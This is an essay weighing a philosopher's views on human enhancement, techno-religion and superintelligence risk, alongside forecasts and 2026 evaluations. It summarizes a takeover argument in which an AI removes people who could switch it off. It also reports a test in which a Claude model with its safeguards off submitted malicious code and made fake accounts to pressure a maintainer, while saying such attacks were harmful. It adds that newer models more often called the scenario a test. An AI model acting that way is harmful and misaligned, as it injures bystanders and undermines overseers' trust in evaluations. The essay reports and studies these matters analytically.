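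Kaeser's own recent writing gives some support to the case for treating ageing. In «Ich esse keine Menschen!» (I Don't Eat People!), posted in February 2026, he defends the dignity of the individual who chooses her own form of life, and he criticizes traditions that rest only on what our ancestors always did. In *Civilization*, a month later, he writes that "no norms can be derived from facts of nature". Both pieces are about custom and power politics, not medicine. Still, if he is right, an adult needn't refuse a treatment for ageing because ageing is natural or because everyone has always aged.

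The charge of turning people into instruments is therefore much weaker when an adult decides about her own body. Kaeser's account of how devices spread is a bigger problem for her. He argues that people are freest to choose a new device when it first appears. Once most people have it, nobody forces the others to buy one, but they can hardly manage without it.

Suppose half the applicants to a university take a drug that improves concentration, and the university admits the top tenth. The other half must take the drug or fall behind, and if everyone takes it, the university still admits only a tenth. Lower prices would answer Thomas's fear of "a future for the elite", but they would increase this pressure. The argument applies to enhancements that help people only by putting them ahead of others, and has little force against resistance to an infection or an extra decade of health, which are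 worth just as much when everyone has them.

An embryo can't consent to being edited, and it may pass the change on to its descendants. Sorgner can reply that parents don't ask permission before teaching a child to speak either. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom Sorgner criticizes, argued that a grown child can challenge her upbringing and reject parts of it, but can't do the same with an edited gene. This objection is stronger when parents choose a talent for her than when they choose resistance to a deadly virus, which she could use in almost any life. In He Jiankui's case, the risk alone is enough reason to object. Leaving a child's genes to chance may have no merit, but nobody knew how likely his edits were to cause harm.

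### Healing and enhancing

In *Die Verbesserung des Menschen*, Heil (2019) writes that enhancement can mean raising human abilities above their "natural" level or giving people entirely new ones. Vogt (2023) similarly distinguishes therapy, which makes up for a bodily deficit, from improvements that provide a range of new abilities. Things people already use every day blur this distinction. FIfF, a German association of computer professionals, lists glasses and pacemakers alongside coffee and Ritalin, and sees permanently merging aids with healthy bodies as the real novelty.

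Vaccination is the hardest case for Kaeser's formula. A measles vaccine gives a healthy woman an immunity she didn't have, without healing her of anything. If Kaeser replies that medicine may also prevent disease, he can no longer use the formula to condemn He Jiankui's attempt to make embryos immune to HIV, since that was prevention too.

Heil's "natural" measure doesn't settle the matter either. A small number of people are born without a working CCR5 gene, so resistance to HIV is beyond most individuals but within the range of the species. Vaccination does differ from what He did in two ways that count against him. Researchers test vaccines in large trials before doctors give them to children, and a vaccinated child doesn't pass her immunity on through her genes.

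The line between healing and enhancing is even harder to draw with ageing. Doctors might prevent a man's heart attack at seventy, cure his cancer at eighty and delay his dementia at ninety. He could then live well past a hundred through ordinary medicine alone. Kaeser's 2004 account of the body gives no reason to object to this, because in a footnote he limits his argument to technology as a condition of freedom and excludes technology that keeps people alive, such as intensive care.

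## Religious expectation, hype and fear of superintelligence

Critics often call transhumanism a religion, partly because religions promised eternal life long before anyone proposed to achieve it through technology. Kaeser himself calls scientism an "ideology" in *Wissenschaft made in China*, where he is thinking of rival states and doesn't mention gods or salvation.

Some of his older headlines come closer to religion. Kaeser's CV lists "Von der Quantenphysik zur Quantenreligion" (From Quantum Physics to Quantum Religion, 2012) and "Von der Technik besessen?" (2015), which can mean "Obsessed with Technology?" or "Possessed by Technology?". In 2017 he published "Leben in Technotopia" (Life in Technotopia), "Auf der Schwelle zum 'Maschinozän'" (On the Threshold of the "Machinocene") and "Beherrschen uns Algorithmen wirklich?" (Do Algorithms Really Rule Us?). The word "really" suggests that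 he doubts it, though his reasons aren't clear from the title.

The title "Anschwellendes Endzeittrompeten" (roughly, Swelling Trumpets of the End Times), from April 2018, is poor evidence of what Kaeser thinks about dangerous machines. It sounds like an attack on people who predict that AI will destroy us, but Kaeser's CV lists the piece under society and economics, not under the separate heading for technology, which explicitly includes AI.

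### Who gets the last word

Schwabe Verlag advertises *Künstliche Intelligenz und smarte Maschinen*, Kaeser's collection of December 2025, as essays on a "new Copernican turn". Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and smart machines may similarly move humans from the centre of our idea of intelligence. The publisher asks whether people should "naturalise" such machines, as a country does with immigrants, and treat them as equals. It says that Kaeser, without cultural pessimism or faith in technology, exposes both the appeal of crediting machines with consciousness and the fatalism that leaves final decisions to algorithms.

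That is advertising, but it fits what Kaeser wrote two decades earlier, in 2004. He observed that people had long spoken loosely of automata that "decide" or "plan", and that they were starting to treat machines as partners, quasi-persons, usurpers and possibly enemies. He didn't want to go back to a life without machines. His epigraph quotes Helmuth Plessner's remark that nobody can run away from them and return to the fields. But he objected to the idea that nobody can stop a *Robot sapiens*, which was already an objection to the kind of fatalism Schwabe describes.

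Kaeser's "Die Rückkehr zur Horde" contains a good argument against letting algorithms make final decisions, though the essay is about politics and doesn't mention AI. He criticizes the "expertocrat", who believes that every political problem has one right solution and that experts know it best. Kaeser finds it extremely questionable to assume that more knowledge automatically gives someone more political authority. The same objection applies to machines, because even if a program could predict the effects of a pension reform better than any minister, it would have no right to decide whose pension to cut.

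This is a reason not to hand over authority, but it doesn't apply to a machine that takes control without anyone's permission, which is the possibility people fear most.

### Technology as religion

Scholars of religion have developed the comparison in more detail. In *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, Krüger (2019) writes that Kurzweil's followers proclaim the "Naherwartung" of a superintelligence. Theologians use this word for the early Christians' belief that Christ would return very soon. Krüger also finds that religious and secular ideas of progress now mix more than they used to. Some of the overlap is open. William Faloon, a co-founder of the Life Extension Foundation, also co-founded a Church of Perpetual Life in 2013, and both organizations support cryonics.

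When Krüger attended a transhumanist congress in London in 2000, nobody he talked to had heard of Kurzweil. He later guessed that the movement would be a short-lived fashion, until Kurzweil's 2005 book revived it. Krüger objects that progress isn't a mathematical quantity, and points out that American life expectancy was falling for the third year in a row while Kurzweil's followers announced the superintelligence. This is a fair objection to a general law of progress, but machines can still improve quickly while life expectancy falls.

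In The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026), the cultural sociologist Stef Aupers describes the four months he spent in Silicon Valley in 2001, when he interviewed about 40 people who worked on advanced computing. Some expected salvation. A programmer who called himself Reason told him, "I will become a god!" Others felt that their own software was alive, because they couldn't predict what it would do. One designer expected people to bargain with AIs as their ancestors had bargained with spirits.

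Aupers explains this with an idea from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who thought that magic arises where people feel powerless before something they can neither understand nor control. This explains the urge to see minds in machines better than gullibility does. The programmers were right that they didn't fully understand their software, and were wrong only if they concluded that a spirit was at work in it. Today's engineers understand large AI models even less. Aupers concedes that the evidence for techno-religion is "overly anecdotal", and people who call themselves Reason are probably not a fair sample of programmers. The essayist Georg Seeßlen (2026) traces the pattern through culture instead of interviews. His *Angstlust, Euphorie und Dystopia* treats AI as the secular successor of gods, demons and androids.

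### Latzer's Swiss survey

Michael Latzer, who studies media change at the University of Zurich, has numbers for a whole country. Latzer (2026), in *Wie die Techno-Religion unsere Welt verzaubert*, a guest article for the Vienna newspaper *Die Presse*, describes an "invisible" religion that has no church and that its believers often don't recognise as one. In his account, people now seek from technology what they once attributed to gods, such as omniscience from generative AI and immortality from mind uploading. He reports these results for Switzerland:

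- Almost half believe in a future superintelligence, and most of those expect it within five years.
- Just under a quarter suspect a higher power behind the suggestions that algorithms make to them.
- A quarter use digital services in a ritual way.
- 15 per cent say they find spiritual peace by doing so, and as many say it takes them beyond their immediate circumstances.

All these figures are higher among younger people. The article omits the sample size, the date of the survey and the wording of the questions, which makes some of the answers hard to interpret. For instance, someone who checks her phone every morning before getting up might count as using it ritually.

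The most striking figure has the least to do with religion. If almost half of the Swiss expect a superintelligence, and most of those expect it within five years, then roughly a quarter or more expect it by about 2031. This is a forecast that will turn out right or wrong, but Latzer counts it as a sign of techno-religion, so his total would include someone who had simply read the research and drawn a conclusion. Belief in a higher power behind the algorithms is a much better measure, and only about half as many people hold it.

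Latzer wants people to examine technology critically and remain responsible for decisions, because those who routinely leave their judgement to algorithms gradually lose the ability to set their own standards. He calls for a new wave of Enlightenment. Kaeser ends "Die Rückkehr zur Horde" with a similar appeal for an Enlightenment that wakes from its slumber.

### A belief can resemble religion and be true

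The resemblance between the singularity and the Second Coming doesn't show that the singularity won't happen. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe expanded from a tiny, dense beginning. Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but he was right.

The comparison does weaken one kind of evidence. If people would hope for rescue by machines just as eagerly whether or not it was coming, their hope is no evidence either way, and anyone who wants to know has to look at the machines. A good critic of techno-religion can make this point without claiming more.

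Replying to an argument about superintelligence only by calling it a substitute for religion breaks a rule Kaeser sets out in "Die Rückkehr zur Horde". He objects there to people who hear "not sentences but symptoms" when an opponent speaks. They say a claim can't be right because a woman or a journalist made it, which spares them from answering it. Kaeser follows Kant, who asked how anyone could show an opponent his mistake after denying that he has any understanding.

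The philosopher Thomas Metzinger shows that one can treat the two questions separately. He signed a warning about superintelligence in 2015, and in 2017 he wrote that Silicon Valley was selling an ancient dream of immortality.

### The case for taking catastrophe seriously

That warning was *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German-language discussion paper for a foundation in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) reported that many AI experts thought it plausible that machines would far surpass people in every field this century. They argued that humans dominate the planet because we are its most intelligent species, and that by 2100 AI would probably be to us what we are to chimpanzees. They added that its goals could be almost anything, because ethical human goals are a tiny subset of all possible goals. They concluded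 that such machines could threaten humanity's existence.

They also argued that a risk can deserve attention even if it's improbable. A 1 in 1,000 chance that eight billion people die means an average of eight million deaths. The arithmetic is correct, but it would apply equally to an invented catastrophe, so the argument requires an independent reason to think the probability isn't one in a trillion.

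The paper is sober in tone. It first recommends a factual, rational debate, and it criticizes irrational fear of useful technology, including self-driving cars. As an example of what can go wrong, it describes the stock market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms interacted unexpectedly and some shares lost more than 90 per cent of their value within minutes before recovering. Mannino and colleagues doubted that a military accident would be so easy to reverse. They thought a ban on all risky AI research was impractical because the work would move to countries with lower safety standards, and they recommended international cooperation modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

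Ten years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did call for an international halt, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an interview that acTVism published in German as *Forscher warnt „Übermenschliche KI würde uns alle töten* (2025), the journalist Lee Fang called the book "If they build it", and Soares corrected him. The word "anyone" matters because Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome would be the same whether the builders were careless or well-meaning.

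1. Engineers train modern AI models instead of writing their rules by hand, so nobody directly chooses what a model ends up pursuing. Evolution, for comparison, rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without people who can switch you off. A machine needn't hate anyone to get rid of them.
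3. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures, but after this one nobody would be left to learn.

The first step is well supported, but it shows only that a model's goals may differ from the intended ones. The claim in the book's title requires that they differ fatally, and practically every time. The fourth step is also open to doubt. If AI improves gradually, engineers can study failures in weaker systems first, although this helps only if stronger systems fail in similar ways.

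Fear of superintelligence partly grew out of the hope for it. Krüger lists Bostrom as a founder of the transhumanist movement of the 1990s and gives *Singularitarian Principles* (2000) as Yudkowsky's most important publication. Wishful thinking explains why someone would look forward to the singularity, but not why he would give up that hope. So although a critic can take this history as proof that the fear is an inverted form of the old faith, I don't think that is the better reading, or at least not the only one.

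Warnings about superintelligence have since reached general readers. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) first wrote his essay *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* for a cultural magazine. In it, he says that AI development must be curbed as soon as possible.

### What Kaeser answers

Kaeser doesn't mention superintelligence or the end of humanity in his essays of February and March 2026, so he doesn't respond there to the premises or the tone of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. His known themes are still relevant to parts of it.

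Kaeser's criticism of machine consciousness bears least on the fear of superintelligence, because a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. Mannino and colleagues treated consciousness as a separate problem. They worried that some future machines might suffer, and wanted ethics committees to supervise such research as they supervise animal experiments. If Kaeser is right about consciousness, there is less reason for that worry.

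Kaeser's criticism of fatalism applies more to the optimists than to the pessimists. Someone who says that superintelligence is coming whatever we do is a fatalist. Yudkowsky and Soares gave their book a conditional title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and wrote it to persuade governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They share Kaeser's view that people can prevent a technical development.

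Kaeser comes close to agreeing with them about competition. *Wissenschaft made in China* opens by saying that computer technology has become the arena of a global power struggle, and goes on to describe a race for progress and power that threatens the planet. It ends with the image of Pandora's box. Kaeser is writing about gene technology by then, but since he uses that image, he can hardly object to alarm as such.

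The human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch takes a position close to the one Schwabe ascribes to Kaeser. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) complain that extreme optimists and extreme pessimists dominate the debate, and ask for accountability instead, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously. Accountability is worth having on almost any view of the future, but avoiding both extremes is not evidence that the truth lies between them.

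### The charge of hype

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest off, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached 100 billion in July. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

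Company leaders, whom critics most often accuse of hype, were slightly too optimistic, but their forecasts were closer than the sceptics'. This counts against dismissing forecasts simply because they sound like hype. It gives less support to Kurzweil's predictions, because 18 months of revenue and test scores can't confirm a singularity in 2045, let alone immortality.

In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If ability on some scale had been doubling every eight months, improving twice as fast would raise its growth over two years from eightfold to 64-fold.

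That is the beginning of what I. J. Good described in 1965, and it would be wrong to call it hype. METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Whether it amounts to an intelligence explosion depends on whether the gains compound. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

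### The charge of needless alarm

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, from October, describes the institute's follow-up.

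The researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often, yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. For the argument about goals, this shows that teaching a machine what people value isn't enough, because a model can give the right answer about ethics and still act against it.

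The test doesn't show that a machine could defeat humanity, or that it would want to. The testers had removed safeguards that normally apply. People also discovered and studied what had happened, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of learning from failure to be impossible with a superintelligence. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also described the situation as a test more often, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to situations they took to be real.

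### How fast institutions let AI change the world

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue against predictions of both salvation and doom without relying on calling anyone a believer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. But they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on the models' abilities. A hospital, for example, can't use a better diagnostic program until it has changed its procedures and settled who is liable for mistakes.

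They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a machine's answer can be verified and open-ended ones. This fits the other evidence from 2026 rather well. FrontierMath problems have definite answers and METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so neither is much evidence of how well AI would run a ministry.

Their argument is strongest for benefits and harms that depend on people adopting AI. An attack can harm people who haven't adopted it, and the maintainer in the British test had not agreed to take part. But the model could reach him only because an institution had given it internet access. Kapoor and his co-authors call the resilience of society the most neglected defence against AI risks, and a software project that carefully checks contributions from strangers is a small example. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that no such defence holds against an opponent far more intelligent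 than the people who built the defence.
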